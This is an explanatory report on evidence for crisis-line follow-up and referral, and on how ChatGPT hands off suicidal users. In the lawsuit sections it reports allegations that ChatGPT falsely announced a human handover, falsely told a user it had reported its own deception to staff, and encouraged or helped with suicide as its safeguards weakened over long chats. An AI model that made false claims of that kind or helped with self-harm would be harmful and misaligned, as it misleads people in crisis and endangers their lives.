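People who receive these calls value them highly. In *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2018), Gould, Lake and colleagues evaluated follow-up by 41 counselors at six centers, using data from 550 callers. Of the callers they interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it kept them safe. Callers' ratings were linked to whether the counselor had talked with them about ways to distract themselves, people they could contact for help, and their reasons for dying.

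The study is good evidence that callers welcome follow-up but weak evidence that it prevents attempts, because it relies on callers' opinions. Those opinions have the same limits as callers' views of the crisis call itself, and people who found the first call useless are less likely to agree to another.

### Attempts and treatment after follow-up

The best-known evidence on suicidal behavior comes from emergency departments rather than crisis lines. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covered 1,640 suicidal patients at nine veterans' hospitals. At five hospitals, patients made a safety plan with a staff member before going home and then received at least two phone calls. Patients at the other four received usual care.

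Over the next six months, medical records showed suicidal behavior, a broader category than attempts, in 36 of 1,186 patients who received the plan and calls (3.0%) and in 24 of 454 who received usual care (5.3%). If the program caused the difference, about one patient in 44 avoided such an episode. Patients in the program also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

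The study compared patients at different hospitals and did not assign them at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of suicidal behavior is also wide, from 0.33 to 0.95. The program offered every patient both a plan and calls, so the study can't show which helped. It is still much stronger evidence than callers' opinions, because it compares recorded events in people who did and did not get the program.

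Other studies also link follow-up after hospital visits to better outcomes. The Lifeline's guidance cites a trial in five countries in which up to nine contacts over 18 months reduced suicides among people discharged from emergency departments. It also cites research linking follow-up before an appointment to higher attendance. But these patients had already reached a hospital, which had their names and contact details. An anonymous caller or someone talking to a chatbot may not have given that information.

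The Veterans Crisis Line tried an even lighter form of follow-up called *caring letters*, short messages that wish the person well and ask for nothing in return. Earlier trials had suggested that such letters could reduce suicide, but they usually came from someone the patient had met. According to the registry entry for its trial, ISRCTN's *Are Caring Letters from other Veterans or counselors more effective* (2020), the crisis line mailed them to 102,365 veterans who had contacted it between June 2020 and June 2021. Each veteran was due to get nine cards over a year, monthly at first and then every two months, with an extra one on Veterans Day. Every card included information on where to get help.

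*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which veterans who had contacted a crisis line were randomly assigned to get cards signed by either a counselor or a fellow veteran. Suicide attempts did not differ between the two groups. Because everyone in the trial got cards, the researchers estimated the effect of the cards themselves by comparing these veterans with people who had contacted the line in the two years before. The veterans who got cards had no fewer recorded suicide attempts than the earlier group, but they used more health care.

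The result for attempts is disappointing but not conclusive. The year of cards fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed both people's lives and their use of health care, so the earlier callers are an imperfect comparison group. The same problem applies to the increase in care. A later part of the program offers a better test, because veterans who contacted the line again after their year of cards were randomly assigned to get three more or none. For now, there is better evidence for a plan followed by a conversation than for a card from a stranger. This matters for chatbots because an automated check-in message would be easy to send and would resemble the card more than the conversation.

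### Calls about someone else

About a quarter of Lifeline calls come from people who are worried about someone else. The 2022 study by Gould and colleagues covers 172 such calls to six centers, all about a person the counselor judged to be at imminent risk. Most callers were relatives (46.5%) or friends (40.7%). Two-thirds of the callers were female, and nearly two-thirds of the people they were worried about were male.

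Callers and counselors came up with at least one action to take on all but one of the calls. Relatives and friends agreed to keep watch over the person (10.5%), talk to them (7.6%), take them to a hospital (7.0%), bring in someone else (7.0%) or remove dangerous items (4.7%). Counselors contacted a mobile crisis team on 27.9% of calls but contacted the person directly on only 2.3%. The Lifeline's guide suggests a three-way call, in which the counselor talks to the person while the relative is on the line.

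Even so, either the caller or the counselor contacted emergency services on 58.1% of these calls about someone else, compared with 43% when people at imminent risk called for themselves in the 2012 study. The counselor can't calm someone who isn't on the line, and often doesn't know how much danger they are in. Emergency services were involved on 80.6% of calls when an attempt was in progress, 36.5% when the caller could rule one out, and 66.7% when it was unclear, so uncertainty alone seems to lead to many dispatches.

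A relative who is with the person can remove much of this uncertainty. Emergency services were involved in 44.4% of calls when the caller's information came from seeing the person face to face and 67.8% when it came from elsewhere, such as a text message. The share was 42.5% when the caller was a relative and 71.4% when the caller was a friend. Relatives may have called about less urgent cases, but someone in the same room can also do things that a distant friend can't. Companies that alert a chatbot user's chosen contact should therefore expect some of those contacts to call the police unless the alert also tells them what else they can do and whom to call for advice.

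The study does not show whether the people at risk were safer afterwards. Mishara and colleagues tested four programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men, and the men had fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts after each program. But the trial had no comparison group without support, so the men may have improved anyway.

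## Trials that tried to get more people to use a crisis line

An anonymous service usually can't call people back, but it can choose how it suggests a crisis line. Several research teams have tested whether the suggestion is more effective when it also responds to whatever is keeping the person from making contact, an approach called barrier reduction. Most randomly assigned people to get either this response or only the usual information. These studies are the closest thing to a test of a chatbot's handoff, although the automated programs they tested sent prewritten messages and did not use generative AI.

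### Koko's menu of reasons

Koko is an anonymous app on which people post about a stressful situation and other users suggest a more helpful way of looking at it. In a separate survey, its users averaged 18 years old and about two-thirds were female. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, 2019). The app randomly assigned each person to a version with or without barrier reduction as soon as they joined, before anyone knew who would have a crisis.

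Software then checked every post for signs that someone might be in danger of serious physical harm from themselves or another person. If it was more than 95% confident, it classified the post within a fraction of a second, without human review. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post, which took them 77 seconds on average. In a test on posts labeled by human coders, 90% of the posts the software flagged were real crises, but it caught only 64% of the crisis posts. The trial therefore leaves out many people whose distress was harder to recognize. It covers the 1,580 users with a flagged post, 775 of whom had the version with barrier reduction.

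The app messaged these users immediately and asked what was troubling them most. If they mentioned something serious, such as suicide or self-injury, it also asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and earlier attempts. The questions stopped as soon as an answer indicated high risk. All flagged users then saw a list of crisis services chosen for their country and problem. After that, users in the control group went back to using the app as usual.

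In the other group, the app asked users to be honest about how likely they were to try these services. The 21.8% who said "very likely" could carry on without further persuasion. The rest saw a menu of five reasons for not making contact and could tap any to read a reply of two or three sentences. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), did not want anyone to call the police (42.5%) or felt that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). Fewer said that they did not trust professionals (19.7%) or had no phone (13.7%).

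The replies acknowledged each worry before correcting it. For example, users who feared the police were told that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. A chatbot would have to check such a claim before repeating it, because in Drapeau's later Lifeline data the rate was below 1% only for dispatches recorded as involuntary.

The researchers had based the menu on Koko users' own explanations for ignoring crisis services. They deliberately left out one of the most common, that the person was not really in danger and could cope alone. They had no way to check this through the app, and contradicting someone who was right might have discouraged that person from seeking help. The precaution was sensible, but it meant the trial did not test a reply to the most common reason Lifeline callers gave for not following a referral.

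### What changed on Koko

Five hours after showing the services, the app asked users whether they had tried any of them. Of the 652 who answered, 48.9% in the barrier reduction group said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group, or one additional person for every 11 who got the new version. This relative increase of 23% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3% to 46%.

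The other 58.7% of flagged users did not answer. If none of them used a service, the shares fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional person for every 23. The paper reports this relative increase as 20%, but its percentages give about 27%. Similar proportions of both groups answered, so missing answers are less likely to have created the difference. But users at high risk were somewhat less likely to answer, so the result is least certain for them.

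The effect on reluctant users may have been larger than the overall result suggests. In the barrier reduction group, 69.0% of those who had said "very likely" later reported using a service, as did 43.3% of the rest, the reluctant users. If the control group had the same share of willing users, and they behaved the same way, about 32% of its reluctant users would have used a service. Barrier reduction would then have raised use among reluctant users by about 11 or 12 percentage points. This estimate also assumes that being asked about likelihood had no effect of its own, which the trial can't establish because the app never asked the control group.

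Asking may have been an important part of the program, because people who have just said how likely they are to do something may think about it more seriously. Neither the kind nor the number of reasons users explored made a clear difference to whether they used a service, although the groups were too small to detect moderate differences. The question, or the extra attention, may therefore have had more effect than the replies.

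A bigger weakness is that nobody checked users' answers with the crisis services. A yes to "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" could mean a long conversation with a counselor or a quick look at a website. Of the users who had told the app that it was wrong and they were not in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service, about the same share as in the whole control group. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been in crisis after all. Many people may also have counted opening a link as trying a service, and users who had received more encouragement may have felt more pressure to say yes. One of the researchers, Morris, co-founded Koko and so has an interest in the result, though random assignment limits how much that could have influenced it.

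### A Dutch self-test and a choice of two buttons

The Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month, and around 70% of them have scores that indicate severe suicidal thoughts. Yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested whether a version of Koko's method could help.

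The researchers recruited visitors to the self-test in late 2022. Anyone who said they were very likely to contact the helpline went straight to its contact details and did not take part. The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 of the others, all of whom were 16 or older and had severe suicidal thoughts. Of these, 772 completed the trial.

Everyone first chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counselor. The control group then read the website's usual advice. The other group read a message written for their reason, with quotes from counselors and from a person who had sought help, and a note that the helpline gets about 450 requests a day. In the protocol, published under the same title, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) describe a deliberately gentle tone. One message expressed respect for the reader's decision but encouraged them to talk to the helpline or to someone close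 to them. At the end, everyone had to choose between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button.

| Outcome | Barrier reduction | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the helpline button | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Men who chose it | 33% | 35% |
| People aged 40 to 70 who chose it | 32% | 27% |
| Stated likelihood of contact before the messages | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Stated likelihood of contact after the messages | 2.78 | 2.55 |

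The messages did not get more people to choose the helpline. Chance could easily produce differences as large as those in the first three rows. This result is informative because the researchers made the trial large enough to detect an effect like Koko's. At the upper end of the confidence interval, barrier reduction would have raised the share choosing the helpline from 35.7% to about 40%, an increase less than half the size of the nine-point difference among the Koko users who answered.

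People who had read the tailored messages said they were more likely to contact the helpline in the future, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging, and some of these people may have called a week later, since an anonymous helpline can't track such calls. But people's stated intentions were only weakly linked to what they did. Those who rated their likelihood one point higher before the messages had 1.23 times the odds of choosing the helpline. If the later ratings were just as weakly linked to action, a 0.2-point increase would lead about one more person in a hundred to choose the helpline.

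The tailored messages may also have led more people to drop out. In the barrier reduction group, 39.5% of people left before the end, compared with 34.2% in the control group. Chance could just barely explain this difference, but a longer text gives a distressed person more opportunities to close the page.

The most common reason people gave for not contacting the helpline, chosen by 27%, was that their problems were not serious enough. Yet the trial's participants scored an average of 33 out of 50 on a scale where 21 or higher indicates severe suicidal thoughts. Another 21% did not believe the helpline could help, and 19% were afraid to talk about their feelings. Explaining how helplines work can correct a misunderstanding about the police, but it may do little for someone who feels undeserving or frightened.

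The control group's result may be more useful to chatbot designers. More than a third of these reluctant people chose the helpline button, while fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers visit the contact page. The comparison is rough, since the people in the trial had volunteered for a study and clicking a button at the end of it differs from finding a page. Still, asking people for a reason and then making them choose between leaving and getting help might have done more than the persuasive text. The trial could not test this because both groups got the question and the buttons.

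### ResourceBot: many replies, no reported calls

ResourceBot aimed to offer barrier reduction when someone's suicidal intent rises. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, tested it on 74 US adults who had thought about suicide in the past week. The team, which included Jaroszewski and Nock from the Koko trial, could cite both Koko and a similar automated trial in which reported use of crisis services had risen. Morris had meanwhile continued this line of work on social media with a randomized test of a single-session program, reported in Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*.

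For two weeks, participants received six short surveys a day on their phones. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves at 2 or more out of 10, ResourceBot started a short exchange, at most once a day. It checked that the person was in distress, offered services to call or text, asked how likely they were to use them, and responded to their reason for not using them. The researchers had lowered the threshold after ResourceBot appeared only twice in a pilot study with eight people.

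In the main study, the app sent ResourceBot 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. An hour later, the app asked whether they had used a crisis service, and none of the 165 answers was yes.

People engaged with the exchange less than the high rate of opening suggests. In 56 of the 192 exchanges they submitted, they had skipped even the first question, about whether they were having a hard time. They reached the question about reasons in only 88. The most common answers were that the services would not help and that they could handle things alone. Only five answers were about the police, which had been a major worry on Koko.

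Many participants had tried crisis lines before and had not found them helpful. A third had called one, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. The 16 who had texted one gave an average rating of 1.2. Before ResourceBot sent any messages, 49 of the 74 participants said that one reason they would not use a crisis line in the future was that they believed it would not help. Someone who remembers an unhelpful call or text exchange will weigh a message about crisis lines against that memory. People recruited for a study of suicidal thoughts may have had worse experiences than most, since those whose call solved the problem would be less likely to qualify. But some of the people who talk to a chatbot will also have found crisis lines unhelpful.

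The study had no control group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot raised or lowered use. Repeated answers from the same person are not independent evidence, and with no reported use among at most 35 people, the true share could still be about 8%. Some participants may have contacted a service more than an hour later. In the separate daily surveys, three participants reported using some kind of crisis help during the two weeks, but only one reported calling a crisis line.

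Participants could also open a list of crisis services at any time, and they selected a service to view 199 times. Some were probably just exploring the app in the first days. Still, participants reported hardly any contacts, which is a good reason not to count a click as a conversation. Counting clicks on the Dutch button is therefore also a generous measure of success, since nobody knows how many of the people who chose it went on to speak to a counselor.

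Coppersmith and colleagues suggest offering people a wider choice of help, including coping skills from safety plans. This seems more promising than making the same case for a hotline every day. Participants rated ResourceBot's usability at about 76 out of 100, so they probably objected mainly to the services it recommended and not to the app.

### A practice call from the hospital

Crisis Line Facilitation goes further than a message by having people call the line before they need it. VA Office of Research and Development's *Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF)*, the registry entry for a randomized trial, describes a single therapist session for veterans in psychiatric hospital wards. From 2016 onward, the trial enrolled veterans at two Michigan hospitals who had been admitted because of a suicidal crisis and had not contacted the Veterans Crisis Line in the past year.

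In the session, the therapist explains how the line works and asks what would make the veteran more or less likely to use it in a crisis. The veteran then calls the line with the therapist in the room. The call lets veterans practice the steps and find out what talking to a counselor is like, which may change their minds in a way a description can't. Veterans in the comparison group got the same printed information and promotional items, a short explanation of the line, and encouragement to seek help if they felt suicidal again. The trial therefore compares the conversation and practice call with good information, which is a harder test than comparing them with no intervention.

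*Developing and Testing Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF) to Encourage Help-Seeking in Adults* (Ilgen, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) reports preliminary results for 301 veterans. Compared with the comparison group, those who had the session seemed to become more comfortable with using the line in a future crisis and more confident that they could. This is a plausible first step, but it concerns how veterans felt about calling. The Dutch trial shows that people can become more willing to contact a helpline without contacting one any sooner.

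The researchers interviewed veterans 3, 6 and 12 months after the session, asking separately about contacts with the line, suicidal behavior and visits to a mental health clinic. A year of follow-up is much better than one hour or one evening. But veterans had to remember when and how often they had contacted the line, and those who had practiced calling it with a therapist may have been more eager to report calling again.

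The researchers also planned to test whether any effect on suicidal behavior came from greater use of the line. This matters because suicidal behavior and use of the line could change independently. A veteran who has talked with a therapist about how to handle the next crisis might cope better without ever calling. More calls might also fail to prevent attempts if the veterans who called were already the most likely to get through the crisis.

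Few chatbots could arrange a session like this, which requires a therapist and a patient already in the hospital. But a chatbot could help someone open a text conversation with a crisis line while they are fairly calm, and stay available while they send the first message. This would test, at a much lower cost, the most distinctive part of Crisis Line Facilitation, which is that the person doesn't make the first contact alone. Crisis lines would have to agree, because practice contacts also take up counselors' time.

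### Why barrier reduction seemed to work only on Koko

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the researchers measured different things. Koko users reported whether they had "tried" a service, usually several hours later. Dutch participants made a choice within minutes, and ResourceBot users answered after an hour. Barrier reduction might take a few hours to work, which only the Koko trial allowed for. Or it might make people more likely to say they had sought help, in which case the Dutch trial is the better guide. None of the three studies used crisis line records to confirm that people had made contact, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

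The control groups also differed. Koko's control group got only a list, while the Dutch control group answered a question about their reasons and then had a direct choice of getting help. This difference would explain both results if the question and an easy next step are what matter. Koko's program would have raised use by adding the question, while the Dutch program would have added only the text to what its control group already had.

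Another possibility is that barrier reduction suits people who are mistaken about what will happen when they make contact. Koko's researchers chose worries they could answer with facts, and their young users may have known little about crisis lines. The Dutch participants were already on the helpline's website and more often doubted themselves or the value of talking. ResourceBot's users doubted the services, and many had experience with them. This explanation fits the pattern best, but it relies on comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and within the Koko trial the type of reason made no clear difference.

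A language model could handle some of these cases better than a menu. It could let people explain their doubts in their own words, ask whether they had used a crisis line before, and suggest a different service if the last one had gone badly. It could also make false promises, such as saying that a counselor will never contact the police. The trials provide no evidence on whether a more flexible conversation would lead to more contacts. The Dutch result suggests that a message can be well designed and well liked without changing what people do next.

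The evidence is more consistent on which service to offer, and it gives chatbots a further reason to offer a crisis line that people can text. When ResourceBot asked people whether they preferred to call or text, 81 answers were for texting and 19 for calling. In Koko's barrier reduction group, 18.5% said they had used Crisis Text Line and 5.2% said they had used a suicide hotline.

### Whether more contacts would prevent attempts

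Getting more people to use crisis lines is valuable only if contact with them helps. VA/DoD's *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (2024), a guideline from the US veterans' health system and Department of Defense, judges the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against crisis lines as a way to reduce suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. The lines may still help, but a trial can't treat contact with one as proof that someone is safer.

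Getting people more care may not be enough either. In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, the veterans who got cards used more care but had no fewer recorded suicide attempts, perhaps because some of the extra care came too late or was the wrong kind.

An effect on suicide attempts would also be very hard to detect in a trial of the usual size. Suppose that 5% of the people a chatbot refers would attempt suicide within six months, and that contacting a crisis line halves this risk, which is optimistic. If a better handoff raised the share who make contact by nine percentage points, as happened on Koko, it would prevent about two attempts per thousand people referred. A trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to detect this reliably.

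The trial of Crisis Line Facilitation had a better chance of showing an effect because recently hospitalized veterans are at much higher risk. But with 301 participants, it could reliably detect only a very large effect. For example, if 20% of the comparison group attempted suicide during the year, the rate in the other group would have to be less than half that. A popular chatbot could reach enough people for a far larger trial, but its operator would also need a way to learn about suicide attempts, which anonymous services rarely have.

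## How deployed chatbots hand people over

Most AI chatbots now treat a suicidal user much as Koko treated its control group, by showing a crisis service and leaving the next step to the person. Several families of people who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued its maker, OpenAI, and two of their cases involve handoff. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company defends itself partly by citing how often ChatGPT referred a teenager to other people. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the family alleges that ChatGPT announced a handover to a human that never happened.

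### Raine: more than 100 referrals

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT guided Adam through preparations for his death and offered to help him write a suicide note, according to Claims Journal (2025). It also alleges that OpenAI used blocking technology on users who wanted copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

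In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Jay Edelson, the family's attorney, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to blame everyone else. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

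The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data that the family's lawyers supplied, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's figure, which also included advice to talk to trusted people that the newspaper may not have classed as a warning. By either count, ChatGPT pointed Raine elsewhere dozens of times.

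It could have done so and also caused harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the family sued, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT may suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent and then, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Counting referrals would not reveal this. Reading out a hotline number many times would not excuse a crisis counselor who also helped a caller prepare a suicide attempt. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company is developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which are better suited to finding safeguards that weaken over time.

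The number of referrals is also weak evidence of whether any of them could have worked. According to OpenAI, Raine told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. Repeating the advice to talk to a trusted person does not address that problem. A counselor who heard the same thing could ask what had happened when he tried and who else might respond. In the ResourceBot study, repeated prompts led to no reported use of a crisis service, which is another reason not to expect much from repetition.

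### A referral that nobody followed up

A similar problem arose in the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. The case never went to court, but her mother, Laura Reiley, later gave NPR a log of nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as her therapist. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT listed steps that included seeking professional help, making a safety plan and contacting 988. It is unclear whether she contacted 988.

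Rottenberg already had a human therapist and was living with her parents, one of whom is a psychologist who studies depression. None of them knew that she was suicidal. In the Lifeline studies, people who already had a provider were the most likely to get care, because they could go back to that provider. But that helps only if they tell the provider what is wrong. Reiley thinks her daughter ignored the advice partly because it came as a long series of bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought Rottenberg's reluctance to confide in her therapist should have led to a conversation about why she was reluctant. Whiteside would also have told her that many people have felt the same shame and still found someone to talk to.

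This is close to barrier reduction, which has had mixed results in trials, so we can't know whether it would have changed anything here. Missed opportunities are also much easier to see in a log after a death. Still, ChatGPT had months of conversation with someone who was hiding the most important thing from their therapist. Crisis counselors rarely have that kind of information, and giving a hotline number made no use of it.

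### Shamblin: a handover that allegedly never happened

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old recent graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists among the parents' claims that ChatGPT showed him a false safety message about a handoff to a human. According to the complaint, the message did not connect him to anyone, and the conversation with ChatGPT continued.

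The family also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide during a conversation that lasted several hours. CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of his messages with ChatGPT and found that the chatbot offered a crisis hotline number only after four and a half hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025). His parents want a finding of responsibility, damages and a court order, their lawyers write in Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

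IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* reports that OpenAI expressed sympathy to the family in a statement to CBS News and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize and respond to signs of distress. In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on all of these cases, saying that initial filings often leave out circumstances that emerge later in court.

If the allegation about the handoff message is true, the message was worse than a cold referral. Someone given a phone number knows they still have to call, but someone who believes a person is about to take over may wait and stop looking for help elsewhere. When nobody comes, they have less reason to believe the next offer. A warm transfer avoids this, but a chatbot with no connection to human staff can't make one, so it should make clear that no person is joining the conversation and that the user will have to make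 contact.

Another lawsuit, involving Allan Brooks, contains a similar claim, though his case concerns a delusion about mathematics rather than suicide. Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own deceptive behavior to OpenAI, and it allegedly answered that it had alerted employees, although it had no means of doing so. The claim comes from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which is involved in the litigation, as reported in Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o*, a page from the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. This is weak evidence about what happened to Brooks, but language models can easily make the error described in both claims, because they can write a convincing message about a transfer whether or not a transfer system exists. Developers can guard against this by letting the model announce a transfer or report only after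 the software has confirmed it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Both cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) concerns the petition to combine them with other suits over ChatGPT, and the coordination took effect in February. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as still an open question, and the claims on both sides remain unproven.

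A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The Shamblins argue that ChatGPT was defective because safer designs were feasible, including ones that end conversations about self-harm or escalate a crisis more effectively. Under product liability law, a court could examine the handoff more closely by comparing ChatGPT with those designs. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely more on other claims, such as negligence.

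The newest of these suits concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he talked about suicide. Ending the conversation stops a chatbot from doing further harm, but it also leaves a person in crisis alone, which crisis lines work hard to avoid. Refusing harmful requests while continuing to talk would avoid both problems, if the chatbot keeps refusing throughout a long conversation.

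Alerting emergency services would be much harder for a chatbot than for a crisis line, and even the responders that 988 centers send sometimes can't find the person. OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might report imminent threats against other people after human review. This position is defensible because an unwanted police visit can do a lot of harm. But it meant that ChatGPT could only offer a referral to an adult at imminent risk, at least until Trusted Contact launched nine months later.

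### Hotline cards and the right country

A hotline referral has to match the user's location. In August 2025, ChatGPT referred people in the US to 988, people in the UK to Samaritans, and everyone else to the online directory findahelpline.com. OpenAI had begun to localize referrals in the US and Europe, planned to add other markets, and wanted to give users one-click access to emergency services. By May 2026, the company described localized helplines as an established feature. Its example for US users was a card headed "Help is available" with the contact details for 988.

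Sending people to a directory avoids giving them a number for the wrong country, but they then have to open a website, find their country and choose a service before they can talk to anyone. Someone who was barely willing to call may give up at any of these steps. A number for the wrong country is worse, because it may not connect, and a person who found it hard to call once may not try a second number. Software that guesses location from language or internet connection will sometimes be wrong, for instance about travelers. A chatbot can reduce this risk by asking which country the person is in before it recommends a service.

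Referrals, which OpenAI relies on, were also the standard reply in the tests by Nepal and colleagues. In March 2026, the nonprofit Partnership on AI held a workshop with AI companies, mental health organizations, clinicians and people who had been through such crises. The resulting analysis, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, finds that most prominent AI companies already use a range of responses, from hotline referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, in which a person steadies themselves by paying attention to their surroundings. The analysis sorts these responses into six common types.

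The companies also share several problems. They have to work out how to hand over users who would rather keep talking to the AI. Assessments of suicide risk predict actual suicides poorly, and privacy limits how much a company can learn about a user to improve those assessments. Partnership on AI also notes that the available clinical guidance was written for conversations between humans, and that legal requirements in different places may contradict each other or lack supporting evidence.

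Referral cards are popular with companies because they are cheap, work at any scale, and don't require deciding which users are in real danger. But the company doesn't connect the user to anyone, and it doesn't learn what the user did next. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute, which would have come closer to a warm transfer. The feature it launched in May 2026 relies instead on someone the user already knows.

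### Trusted Contact, step by step

Trusted Contact lets an adult user of ChatGPT choose one person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in danger. It extends an earlier feature that alerts parents when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

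1. The user nominates another adult in ChatGPT's settings and provides an email address and, ideally, a phone number.
2. That person gets an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept it. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems watch for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
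4. When these systems flag a conversation for human review, ChatGPT informs the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or ChatGPT itself. The alert explains that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

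The most valuable part of this design is that users consent in advance. A user who nominates a friend during a calm period has already agreed that someone may be told and chosen who, which avoids much of the dispute over emergency dispatch. The notice in the fourth step is only that OpenAI *may* notify someone, so it also avoids the kind of false statement that the Shamblin family alleges.

The sample alert on the help page includes useful guidance. It tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, links to tips for a supportive conversation, and advises calling emergency services or a crisis helpline if they fear immediate danger. This guidance matters because relatives and friends often involve emergency services when they are unsure how serious the danger is. But the alert can't remove that uncertainty, because it tells the contact only that suicide came up, whereas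 a 988 counselor who contacts 911 has to explain why the risk seems imminent. OpenAI leaves out the details to protect the user's privacy, and many users would probably refuse to enroll if a friend could read their chats.

OpenAI describes no steps after the alert, while crisis centers in the 988 network must confirm that responders reached the person after an emergency dispatch. A trusted contact may be asleep, at work or away from their phone. OpenAI warns users of this and says the feature is not an emergency service. An hour's wait for review, followed by an unknown wait for the contact, could be too long for someone close to an attempt. The feature seems better suited to a crisis that builds over several hours or days.

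### Who can find it and who will use it

Four months after the launch, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the feature was difficult to locate and that setting it up could be a challenge for someone in crisis. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, desktop users need only click their profile name, open Settings and choose the Trusted Contacts menu, but they won't look there unless they know the feature exists.

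The contact has to accept the invitation before the feature becomes active, so even a prominent button may be useless to someone who first hears of the feature on the night of a crisis. Companies would do better to suggest it well before a crisis or after one has passed. A chatbot could raise it when a user mentions feeling low but is in no immediate danger, much as a counselor helps a caller write a safety plan for next time.

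OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but shared no figures on enrollment or alerts. The feature doesn't cover workplace and university accounts, which leaves out students who use ChatGPT through their school. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, called it a small step in the right direction. She said that users can easily avoid it by switching accounts, and that it could hurt a vulnerable person if the friend they nominate turns them down.

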